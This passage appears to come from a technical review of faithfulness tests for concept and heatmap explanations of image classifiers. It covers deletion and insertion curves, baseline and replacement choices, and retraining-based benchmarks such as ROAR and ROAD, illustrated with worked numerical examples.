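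Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, changed this test in several ways. They let a concept span several directions in the network's last feature layer, and assigned each part of a picture to the concept most active there. They removed these regions in order of relevance and inpainted the gaps to keep the pictures fairly realistic. They also plotted accuracy against the share of pixels deleted instead of the number of concepts, because otherwise a method with large regions would seem better just by removing more of the picture at each step.

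Vielhaben and colleagues compared several ways of finding concepts on ten ImageNet classes, including airliners, zebras and police vans. In two variants, which required concepts to be perpendicular, accuracy fell after the first deletion and then stayed flat. They concluded that these variants had found only one relevant concept. Of the remaining methods, their preferred version of MCD produced the strongest decline in accuracy, ahead of a simpler clustering method and ACE.

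The flat curves show a weakness in the test. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that the easiest way to get the steepest possible drop is to treat the whole object as one concept. Deleting "the police van" from a picture of a police van will ruin the prediction, but the explanation shows nothing that an ordinary heatmap wouldn't. Once the object is gone, deleting more concepts does little to test the rest of the ranking. A steep drop therefore counts in favour of a concept explanation only if it continues over several concepts.

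In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues kept MCD's relevance scores but took the regions from a segmentation model trained on masks drawn by people. Their method, HU-MCD, passes a mask through the network's layers along with the image instead of filling a region with a colour. The network then largely ignores activations that come only from the masked area.

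They ran deletion and insertion on 500 pictures from the same ten classes, with a random order for comparison. HU-MCD did best in both tests, although its lead over MCD was smaller for insertion, and MCD did better than HU-MCD on a measure based on rebuilding the class scores from the concepts. ACE was close to random on insertion. Insertion is harder because the network starts from a fully masked picture, and one or two restored parts may not be enough for it to recognise anything. Vielhaben and colleagues had left insertion out because it needed much better ways of filling the gaps.

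To get meaningful averages, Grobrügge and colleagues deleted only concepts that were present in at least 75 per cent of the pictures. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it can miss Clever Hans effects. A filter like this would exclude the source tag that identified the horse pictures, because the tag appeared in only about a fifth of them.

Region tests have another limitation that channel tests avoid. A region test assigns each part of the picture to its most active concept, so deleting that part also removes every weaker concept there. If "striped" and "horse-shaped" are both active on a zebra's flank, painting over the flank removes both, but the test attributes the effect to the more active one.

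### When one concept can stand in for another

Networks often have more than one way to reach the same answer, and deletion tests handle this badly. Take a made-up class score with three concepts:

$$f = 3\max(a_1, a_2) + a_3,$$

where every activation is 1, so the score is 4. Concepts 1 and 2 are substitutes, like two channels that both respond to wheels. Removing concept 1 alone changes nothing, because concept 2 takes its place, and the same is true the other way round. Removing concept 3 lowers the score by 1. The drops are 0, 0 and 1, which makes concept 3 look like the only one that matters, although concepts 1 and 2 together account for three quarters of the score.

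Cumulative deletion gives a different picture. The table shows three orders; swapping concepts 1 and 2 gives the same scores.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Mean drop | Scores during insertion | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 1, 0 | 1.75 | 0, 3, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 1.5 | 0, 1, 4, 4 | 2.25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3, 0 | 1.25 | 0, 3, 4, 4 | 2.75 |

In the deletion test, removing both substitutes first scores better, because the output doesn't drop until both are gone. Ranking the concepts by their individual drops instead puts concept 3 first. The individual drops are correct, but this ranking's mean drop is 1.5, the same as the average over all six possible orders, so it does no better than chance.

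The best order for insertion is different again: concept 1, then concept 3, then concept 2, because restoring concept 2 adds nothing once concept 1 is back. This is the worst order for deletion. A relevance method that splits the 3 evenly between the substitutes gives 1.5, 1.5 and 1 and does best on deletion, while one that assigns all of it to one substitute gives 3, 0 and 1 and does best on insertion. Neither method is wrong, and researchers who report only one test are in effect choosing between them.

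Partial changes give different results again. Adding a little of concept 1 or 2 raises the score three times as fast as adding the same amount of concept 3. When each activation varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the total Sobol indices are about 0.51 each for concepts 1 and 2, and 0.14 for concept 3. Random multipliers rarely leave both substitutes at full strength, so the index reflects importance that deleting one concept at a time misses.

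Researchers can also search for sets of concepts directly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of concepts whose joint removal changes the prediction, where removing only some of them would not. Suppose that the network in the example keeps its answer as long as the score is above 2. The only such set is then concepts 1 and 2, which excludes concept 3 even though it had the largest individual drop. The search is difficult because there are so many combinations. One YOLOv6 layer that Dreyer and colleagues examined has 512 channels, which gives 130,816 pairs, not counting larger sets.

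This matters for claims that something is *not* important for a class. If deleting the watermark channels barely changes the score for "safe", the watermark may be unnecessary in that picture, but the network may still rely on it when other evidence is missing.

### Tests that cannot fail

A deletion test is evidence only if a bad explanation could have failed it. In some tests that is impossible. Suppose that researchers delete concepts in the last layer before the class score, where the score is a plain weighted sum:

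$$f = \sum_i a_i w_i.$$

The relevance of concept $i$ is $a_i w_i$, and setting $a_i$ to zero lowers the score by that amount. After $k$ deletions, the total drop is the sum of the $k$ relevances removed, so deleting the most relevant concepts first gives the largest possible drop at every step. A network with random weights would give the same perfect result, because the result follows from the score being additive in the concepts.

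MCD's relevances add up to the class score, apart from the bias. Instead of relying on this sum, Vielhaben and colleagues tested the relevances by deleting regions of the image and running the network again, so the test could have shown that the relevances were wrong.

This problem affects a study of CLIP, a network that classifies pictures by comparing them with text labels. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained a layer that translates CLIP's representations of the picture and the label into 4,751 named concepts, such as "large wings". Each concept's contribution is the product of its value for the picture and its value for the label, and the new class score is the sum of these contributions. To test the explanation, they subtracted the largest contributions from this score.

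The resulting drop is by definition the sum of the subtracted numbers. It averaged 0.031 across pictures for the top concept, 0.082 for the top three, 0.126 for the top five and 0.226 for the top ten. Subtracting more positive numbers always gives a larger drop, but Ozdemir and colleagues treated the steady increase as confirmation that the concepts were causally involved.

When Ozdemir and colleagues removed the top ten concepts, the predicted class changed for 16.9 per cent of 5,000 pictures, compared with 1.4 per cent when they removed ten random concepts as a control. This comparison can't validate the test, because the ten largest contributions always add up to at least as much as any other ten. The control was also weak. On average, only about 490 of the 4,751 concepts contributed more than 0.01 to a picture's score, so a random ten would typically include about one of them. The 16.9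 per cent figure gives some indication of how much the decision depends on a few concepts, but only for the new score. Ozdemir and colleagues concluded that CLIP itself uses these concepts, although the test never changed CLIP or ran it again.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a harder control on a similar model, whose score is also a sum of concept contributions. They drew random concepts only from those that supported the prediction. There are typically about ten of these, so a random three often includes one of the top three. The model classified 81.74 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Removing the top three concepts reduced this to 12.87 per cent, and removing three random supporting concepts reduced it to 47.80 per cent. Keeping only the top three preserved 79.16 per cent, against 54.91 per cent for a random three.

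Part of that gap is again arithmetic, since larger contributions affect a sum more. But addition alone doesn't guarantee that three concepts will be nearly enough to produce the whole decision. The test still doesn't show whether the concept labelled "striped fur" responds to striped fur.

In another experiment, which comes closer to that question, Shi and colleagues strengthened the concepts that an object detector had found in each picture and classified the pictures again. Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. When they shuffled which label belonged to which concept, accuracy was 81.08 per cent. The difference was much larger on a collection of bird photographs, where accuracy was 83.16 per cent with the correct labels and 53.54 per cent with the shuffled ones.

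The shuffled labels did not work as well as the real ones, so it matters that the labels match the concepts. The size of the gain is less convincing. For the training pictures, the detector searched only for concepts associated with the correct class, and if the test labels were produced the same way, they partly reveal that class. In a separate check on ImageNet, removing the concepts that the detector hadn't searched for raised accuracy from 81.91 to 86.46 per cent, almost as much as strengthening the detected ones did.

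The concept-flipping test in L-CRP is stronger on both counts. Dreyer and colleagues changed activations inside the network and reran the layers above, so relevance scores from a hidden layer could easily have failed to predict the result. For one layer of the UNet, they also showed the curve for a random order. The summary scores leave out a random order, but they include rankings by activation, which are a tougher control. Many randomly chosen channels are barely active, so setting them to zero does almost nothing, whereas ranking by activation removes the strongest channels first. Ranking by relevance still produced larger drops on all four networks.

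## How the baseline value changes the score

An ordinary image classifier requires a number for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its number with another one, the baseline value. Removing a concept inside the network likewise means replacing its activations with baseline values. A drop in a deletion curve is the change in the network's output after this replacement, so a different baseline value can give a different drop even when the network and the explanation stay the same.

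### How a ranking can reverse

Take a made-up class score of $2a_1 + a_2$, where concept 1 has an activation of 1 and concept 2 has an activation of 3. The score is 5. Across the whole dataset, the mean activations are 0 and 2.5. (A concept defined as a direction can have negative activations, so a mean of 0 doesn't imply that concept 1 never occurs.)

| Concept | Activation | Mean | Drop when set to zero | Drop when set to its mean |
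|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Concept 2 matters more when the baseline value is zero, but concept 1 matters more when each concept's mean is used instead. Both results are correct. Setting a concept to zero measures everything it adds to the score, while replacing it with its mean measures only what it adds beyond its usual level. If concept 2 had an activation of 2 instead of 3, replacing it with its mean would raise the score by 0.5.

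LRP gives these two concepts relevances of 2 and 3. A deletion test would support that ranking if it replaced the concepts' values with zeros, but contradict it if it replaced them with means.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, showed that the baseline affects which explanation method scores best for any linear model. Replacing features with zero makes the best removal order follow each feature's weight times its value. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gives this order for a linear model. Adding random noise to a feature instead leaves its original value in place, and the average effect depends only on the weight. Picard and colleagues concluded that saliency, also called sensitivity analysis, is the best method in that case.

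That conclusion needs a small correction because their noise lies between 0 and 1. Adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the score on average, so saliency's order gives the highest deletion curve instead of the lowest. With noise between −1 and 0, the result holds as stated. In the example, such noise would lower the score by an average of 1 for concept 1 and 0.5 for concept 2, again reversing the ranking that zeroing gives.

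### What fills the hole in a picture

The effect can be large in photographs. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, divided a picture of a dog into segments and covered all but one of them. The network's probability for "Eskimo dog" fell from 83 per cent to 9 per cent when they painted the covered segments black, but only to 77 per cent when they painted each one in its own mean colour, because the patches formed a blurred version of the dog.

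They then compared eight ways of colouring segments on 100 ImageNet pictures. Six fixed colours, including black, white and pink, had similar effects, and so did a random colour for each segment. Filling each segment with its own mean colour hid much less, especially when they cut the pictures into many small segments, because small segments are often nearly uniform. If the deletion curve is flat with this filling, it may only be because the evidence was never removed.

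Realistic filling can fail in the same way. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap marks the snow, but an inpainting program is likely to replace it with more snow. The classifier's score for "husky" then stays high, so the correct heatmap is rated poorly. This is a particular problem for background cues, and inpainting would work better on a watermark because it differs from its surroundings.

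### Forty ways to remove the same pixels

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much such choices affect the ranking of explanation methods. They used 100 randomly selected ImageNet pictures and five replacements, or "imputers":

- the mean colour of the dataset;
- the corresponding pixels from a random training picture;
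- a single colour drawn from those in the picture itself;
- a simple inpainting program that extends the surrounding pixels;
- a diffusion model, which generates realistic content to fit the rest of the picture.

They combined these with four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of a ResNet50 that had gone through different training, which makes 40 set-ups. In each one, they ranked several standard methods and a random order by the area under the deletion curve. A good explanation has a small area in most-relevant-first (MoRF) order and a large one in least-relevant-first (LeRF) order. (One equation in the preprint labels these directions the wrong way round, but its diagram of the curves has them right.)

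The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. Even the top position changed, as four of the results show:

| Rank | Training pictures, MoRF | Training pictures, LeRF | Diffusion model, MoRF | Diffusion model, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

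Integrated Gradients ranks first twice and last twice. A reader who saw only the first column could reasonably conclude that it was the most faithful of the three methods, or the least faithful if they saw only the second.

### Measuring the replacement itself

Blücher and colleagues scored the replacements separately from the explanations to find out which set-ups are reliable. They removed regions in random order, recorded the probability of the class that the network had originally predicted, and took the area under that curve, which they call the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. If removing random regions quickly lowers the probability, R-OMS is low, and they regard the set-up as unreliable. R-OMS is the area under the random-order control curve, so researchers who already have that curve need no further experiments to calculate it.

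They then varied one choice at a time to see how much R-OMS changed. They also included a vision transformer in this analysis and varied the shape of the regions, from plain squares to outlines of objects.

| Choice | Typical spread in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The choice of replacement matters most, but it interacts with the number and size of the regions. Simple replacements, such as the mean colour, gave a higher R-OMS with a few large regions, while the two inpainting methods did better with many small ones. Only one of the two ResNet50s still recognised pictures with large patches of mean colour, apparently because it had learned in training to ignore uninformative patches. A person can't judge by eye which altered pictures a network will handle well.

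The diffusion model had the highest R-OMS throughout. In the vision transformer, which can process a picture with some patches left out, the diffusion model's score was close to that of real omission. Pixels from other training pictures had a low R-OMS even though they are real image content, because they add evidence for other classes that conflicts with the rest of the picture.

R-OMS also helped explain why the rankings disagreed. MoRF rankings agreed fully when R-OMS was high, and LeRF rankings agreed best when it was medium. When R-OMS was low, the random order beat established methods. Across the 40 set-ups, R-OMS correlated with how closely a ranking matched the most common one, at 0.79 for MoRF and 0.45 for LeRF. The corresponding correlations for the number of regions were 0.57 and 0.53.

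However, a high R-OMS shows only that the network can still recognise the original class. The replacement may have avoided unnecessary damage, or it may have left the evidence in place. The dog covered in patches of mean colour and the husky with repainted snow would both score well. R-OMS can therefore detect replacements that are too destructive, but not those that remove too little.

### Combining the two removal orders

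Blücher and colleagues' main remedy was to combine the two removal orders. Write $A_{\text{MoRF}}$, $A_{\text{LeRF}}$ and $A_{\text{rand}}$ for the areas under the three curves, where $A_{\text{rand}}$ is R-OMS. An explanation's gain over random order is $A_{\text{rand}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$ for one order and $A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{rand}}$ for the other. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is their sum:

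$$\text{SRG} = (A_{\text{rand}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}) + (A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{rand}}) = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}.$$

The random-order term cancels because one gain lies below the random curve and the other lies above it. This leaves the area between the two curves, which is essentially the older ABPC.

Each gain has a limit that depends on how destructive the replacement is. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the MoRF gain can't exceed $A_{\text{rand}}$ and the LeRF gain can't exceed $1 - A_{\text{rand}}$. A harsh replacement leaves little room below the random curve, and a gentle one leaves little room above it. The two limits always add up to 1. In this made-up case, one explanation gets very different gains but the same SRG:

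| | Gentle replacement | Harsh replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order area (R-OMS) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| MoRF area | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| LeRF area | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MoRF gain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| LeRF gain | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| SRG | 0.4 | 0.4 |

SRG reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Its scores also varied less across set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain.

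Blücher and colleagues then used SRG for a final comparison, with 25 regions and the simple inpainting program. A region's Shapley value is its average effect when added to every possible set of the other regions, so computing it also requires a replacement. Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same replacement as the test and 0.40 with the worst-performing replacement they tried, compared with 0.35 for LRP, 0.25 for saliency and 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. Using the same replacement for the explanation and the test therefore gives an advantage, but in this comparison it did not change which method ranked first.

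Blücher and colleagues concluded that SRG resolves the disagreement and separates the test from the replacement, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this. In any one set-up, every method has the same random curve, so subtracting it can't change how the methods rank. Any improvement must come from using both removal orders, and the areas under the curves for those orders still depend on the replacement.

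The two-concept example shows that the explanation SRG scores higher can still depend on the baseline value. Suppose an explanation ranks concept 2 first. With zeros as the baseline, the scores are 5, 2 and 0 in MoRF order and 5, 3 and 0 in LeRF order, so the average gap (LeRF minus MoRF) is +0.33. With means as the baseline, the scores are 5, 4.5 and 2.5 in MoRF order and 5, 3 and 2.5 in LeRF order, so the average gap is −0.5. An explanation that ranks concept 1 first gets gaps of −0.33 and +0.5, so it scores lower than the first explanation with zeros and higher with means.

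Picard and colleagues computed SRG for 12 explanation methods with 10 baselines, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50V2, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the baseline. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not tested enough replacements that remove a lot of information. SRG is a clear improvement on a single removal order, but rankings that agree across one set of replacements may not agree across others.

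Picard and colleagues prefer to find a better baseline. For each network, they generated an image that makes the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. These images removed information more efficiently than the usual baselines while staying closer to the network's training data. They look very different across networks, so what counts as "blank" depends on the network.

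### Choosing settings to favour a method

Researchers who introduce an explanation method usually choose the settings used to test it. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how much someone could gain by choosing those settings selectively. On MNIST digits, with uniform noise as the replacement, LRP had the worst deletion area of three methods, with 25.19 compared with 20.23 for saliency and 23.94 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. With blurring instead of noise, LRP had the best, with 19.31 compared with 22.96 for saliency and 24.87 for KernelSHAP. Both replacements are common, so a reader would have no reason to suspect either result.

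They then searched systematically on four image collections for settings that favoured a chosen method over the other two. The search covered three replacements, three region sizes and the option of normalising the relevances. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could put any of the three methods first. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank to 74.21 against 74.66. Three of their eight attempts to replace the method that won under the standard settings succeeded, so the choice of settings can sometimes decide a comparison.

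The Mean Resilience Rank, proposed as a remedy, ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averages the ranks. With three methods, one that always ranks best scores 0 and one that always ranks worst scores 0.67. Across all four collections, LRP scored 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14), KernelSHAP 0.31 (0.31) and saliency 0.41 (0.30). Given these standard deviations, the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that LRP is better.

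Averaging over settings makes it harder to pick a convenient one, but someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and a biased list would bias the average. The average also gives a poor replacement as much weight as a good one. Wickstrøm and colleagues add that the ranks depend on which methods are compared and that the calculation soon requires a lot of computation. They recommend also reporting the results for each collection, because an average can hide them.

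### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Concept deletion has the same problem. Setting a concept's activation to zero isn't necessarily neutral, even though inactive units output zero in many networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which removes components of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value. The main alternatives are the concept's mean activation and a resampled activation, which is the concept's value for another, randomly chosen input.

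In a purely additive score, resampling and the mean give the same average drop, but they can differ if the network has a threshold. Suppose concept 2 has an activation of 0 in half of the pictures and 5 in the other half, so its mean of 2.5 never occurs. In the current picture, its activation is 3.

| Baseline value | Average drop if the score is $a_2$ | Average drop if the score is $\max(0, a_2 - 2)$ |
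|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1 |
| Mean (2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resampled (0 or 5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Depending on the threshold, the same concept can seem to support the class, support it half as much, or count against it. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds the most common activation as another possible baseline, which avoids using an average that falls between two groups of values.

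The baseline that does the least damage to a network has varied across experiments. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that setting channels to zero did much less damage than setting them to their means in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger found a few cases in small fully connected networks where the mean did slightly less damage. In transformers, zero usually does more damage than the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that a transformer's components all add their outputs to a shared signal that later components read. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can shift that signal away from its usual range, whereas the mean preserves the component's typical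 contribution.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a value. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or give it contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that keeps the network's outputs closest to the originals on average.

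They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which it had to choose the correct one of two names. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0 per cent as much as using the mean and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. All four methods remove the same information about the input, so most of the damage from the other three came from spoofing.

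The choice of baseline also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a more careful method, which replaced activations with those from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant.

Directions add a further difficulty. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* defines removal as the smallest change to a layer that brings the concept's activation to zero. For a concept with direction $v$ and a layer with activations $h$, this gives

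$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\,v.$$

In the two-channel layer from the previous section, the activations were (2.6, 0.8), the score was their sum and concept B had direction (0.6, 0.8). The formula changes the activations to (1.28, −0.96) and lowers the score by 3.08, while setting B's coefficient to zero lowers it by only 1.4. The formula removes more because concept A also points partly in B's direction. It also produces a negative activation, which is impossible in a channel that replaces negative sums with zero.

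No study of concept deletion in image classifiers appears to be as broad as Blücher and colleagues' work on pixels. Li and Janson compared baseline values for measuring the importance of components in a language model, but not for ranking explanation methods. The L-CRP comparison of relevance with activation used only zero as the baseline. Nobody seems to have checked whether using means would widen relevance's lead over activation. It might, because setting a channel to its mean hardly changes it if the channel is strongly active in every picture.

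For statements about a class, the choice of pictures used to compute the mean also matters. If the score is a weighted sum and researchers replace each concept's activation with its mean over the class, the average drop over the class is exactly zero for every concept, even one that supplies nearly the whole score, because differences above and below the mean cancel. Using the mean over all classes avoids this, but the drop then measures what distinguishes the class from the others. If a concept has an activation of 3 in every picture of every class and a weight of 1, setting it to zero lowers the score by 3, while setting it to the overall mean changes nothing. The network uses this concept to compute the score even though the concept doesn't help distinguish one picture from another.

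## Inputs and activations the model never saw in training

Image classifiers usually learn from intact photographs, but a deletion test runs them on photographs with parts removed. These can be off-distribution, meaning unlike the training images. If the class score falls, the deletion curve doesn't show whether the photograph lost evidence that the network uses or the network handles off-distribution inputs poorly.

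Write $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the altered one, and $g$ for the score the network would give if it could simply ignore the deleted part. The drop then has two parts:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \underbrace{[f(x) - g]}_{\text{lost evidence}} + \underbrace{[g - f(x')]}_{\text{strangeness}}.$$

If the score falls from 8 to 3 and $g$ is 6, only 2 of the 5 points come from lost evidence. Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing follows the same idea. However, $g$ has no fixed value, because ordinary training doesn't determine how a classifier should respond to a missing pixel. The remedies below differ mainly in what they use in place of $g$.

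### Random holes, mazes and cartons

The effect can be enormous. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. A ResNet50 that classified 76.68 per cent of intact pictures correctly managed 0.5 per cent of these. A new ResNet50, trained from scratch on pictures with the same kind of damage, reached 63.53 per cent. So the remaining pixels still held most of the information a network needs. (The new network may have learned to use different clues, so the gap isn't a pure measure of strangeness.)

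*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows that unfamiliar inputs affect some explanations more than others, so comparing each curve with a random-order control doesn't remove the effect. On a VGG-16, removing random pixels at first lowered the class score faster than removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a method that produces smooth heatmaps from a late convolutional layer. This doesn't show that the random ranking was the better explanation, because the two rankings alter the image differently. Following Grad-CAM's ranking removes connected regions, while random removal leaves isolated specks across the image. The three heatmap methods that did best in the same test also mark isolated pixels.

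A further experiment tested the effects of the removed pixels' location and isolation separately. It selected a pool of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM values and removed a random subset of them. This lowered the score more than either ordinary Grad-CAM removal or random removal across the whole image. The difference was largest when about half the pool was removed, and it disappeared as the subset approached the whole pool and the holes merged. Both location and isolation therefore affect the score, so a fair random control needs holes with the same shape and total area.

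Strange inputs can also push a network towards particular answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out small squares covering a random half of each ImageNet picture, a ResNet50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. If someone blacks out a watermark to test whether a network uses it to detect cartons, the black squares might themselves raise the "carton" score and hide the effect of removing the watermark.

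The bias can make a deletion test useless for comparing explanations. Jain and colleagues tested explanations from LIME, which scores regions by switching them on and off. They removed the top regions from pictures shown to a ResNet50, using four explanations of each picture: one for that ResNet50, one for a second ResNet50 with a different random start, one for a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed the first ResNet50's answers at about the same rate.

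With the vision transformer, Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting over them. In this test, the transformer's own explanation did best, and removing the patches picked by the random explanation changed few answers. Missing patches are also new to a transformer trained on whole pictures, but training with them barely changed its behaviour, which suggests they do little harm. Leaving patches out is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work for convolutional networks.

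*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) treats the bias as a calibration problem. Calibration rescales the outputs of the network under test without changing its weights. It might correct a consistent bias towards "carton", but it can't recover evidence that the black squares stopped the network from using.

### Retraining on the damaged pictures

To remedy this, Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR). They computed heatmaps for all training and test pictures, replaced the most relevant pixels with the mean colour, trained new networks on the result and measured their accuracy. If a heatmap is good, replacing those pixels should leave little for the new networks to learn from. They repeated the training five times for each heatmap method and each share of pixels replaced.

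Retraining was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, 4 of which carried information about the label. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so the ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone, as it should. On photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy heatmaps, did much better.

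However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. That inference seems too generous, because the original network may have ignored pixels that were informative about the label. ROAR can just as easily give a faithful heatmap a poor score. Suppose a network recognises horses only by a photographer's tag, and a faithful heatmap marks the tag. With the tag removed, a new network learns to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy barely falls. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features of a dataset than a measure of one particular model.

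### When the hole gives away the answer

Retraining also lets a network learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the masks, the black-and-white maps of the pixels that would be removed based on a heatmap. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full pictures.

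They separated the two sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled picture, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information from the mask, and the third is the part of the mask's information that the filling hides.

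Suppose the class is whether an object is on the left or the right, and both are equally common. Masking with a perfect heatmap removes the whole object, so the remaining pixels carry 0 bits about the class and the mask carries 1. If the hole is filled with grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the hidden part of its information is 0 bits. The filled image then carries 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the class, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the object has been removed. If the filling leaves no trace, the hidden part is 1 bit and the filled image carries 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

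Remove and Debias (ROAD) therefore fills in missing pixels in a way that is hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Adjacent missing pixels depend on one another, so ROAD solves for all of them together. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. When they filled the missing pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61 when the model was retrained and 0.58 when it was not.

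Retraining also made much less difference to the rankings. Those produced with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94, so ROAD skips retraining. Testing one method then took 33 seconds instead of 3,903 and used the original network. But agreement between removal orders does not prove that either is right. Large holes also remain a problem, because averaging neighbouring pixels fills them with a featureless blur.

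Hiding the mask doesn't stop its shape from affecting the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs at random. Neither uses any information about a network. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
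| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Without retraining, scattered holes did more damage than connected ones at first. With retraining, connected holes do far more damage, because a network can learn to compensate for small scattered holes but not for a missing bird. Song and colleagues then smoothed real heatmaps, which can't add information about the network. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Some of that gain might be legitimate, since blurring can remove noise, but noise removal can't explain the rectangle's score.

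### Teaching the network about holes

A gentler approach is to continue training the original network on images with randomly placed holes. The holes then carry no information about the class, and the same adapted network can be used to test every explanation method.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, trained on pictures with deleted patches to compute the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). They divided each picture into 16 patches and deleted one at random in half of the training pictures. To test a heatmap, they deleted each patch in turn and correlated the drops in the class score with the total relevance in each patch. The test pictures therefore have the same kind of damage that the network was trained on.

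After extra training, ResNet50 classified intact images slightly more accurately than before (76.92 per cent, up from 76.12). When Hesse and colleagues deleted whichever single patch did the most harm, accuracy was 41.94 per cent before the extra training and 53.97 per cent after it. The loss from deleting that patch shrank from about 34 points to 23, so perhaps a third of the original loss occurred because the model had not seen such images in training, rather than because evidence was missing.

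After about seven hours of extra training, the network's probability for the correct class differed from the original network's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet50 and a VGG-16. The small difference is reassuring, though the two networks could still rely on different evidence. Testing whole patches doesn't measure how well an explanation ranks the pixels within them, and deleting one patch at a time misses evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image.

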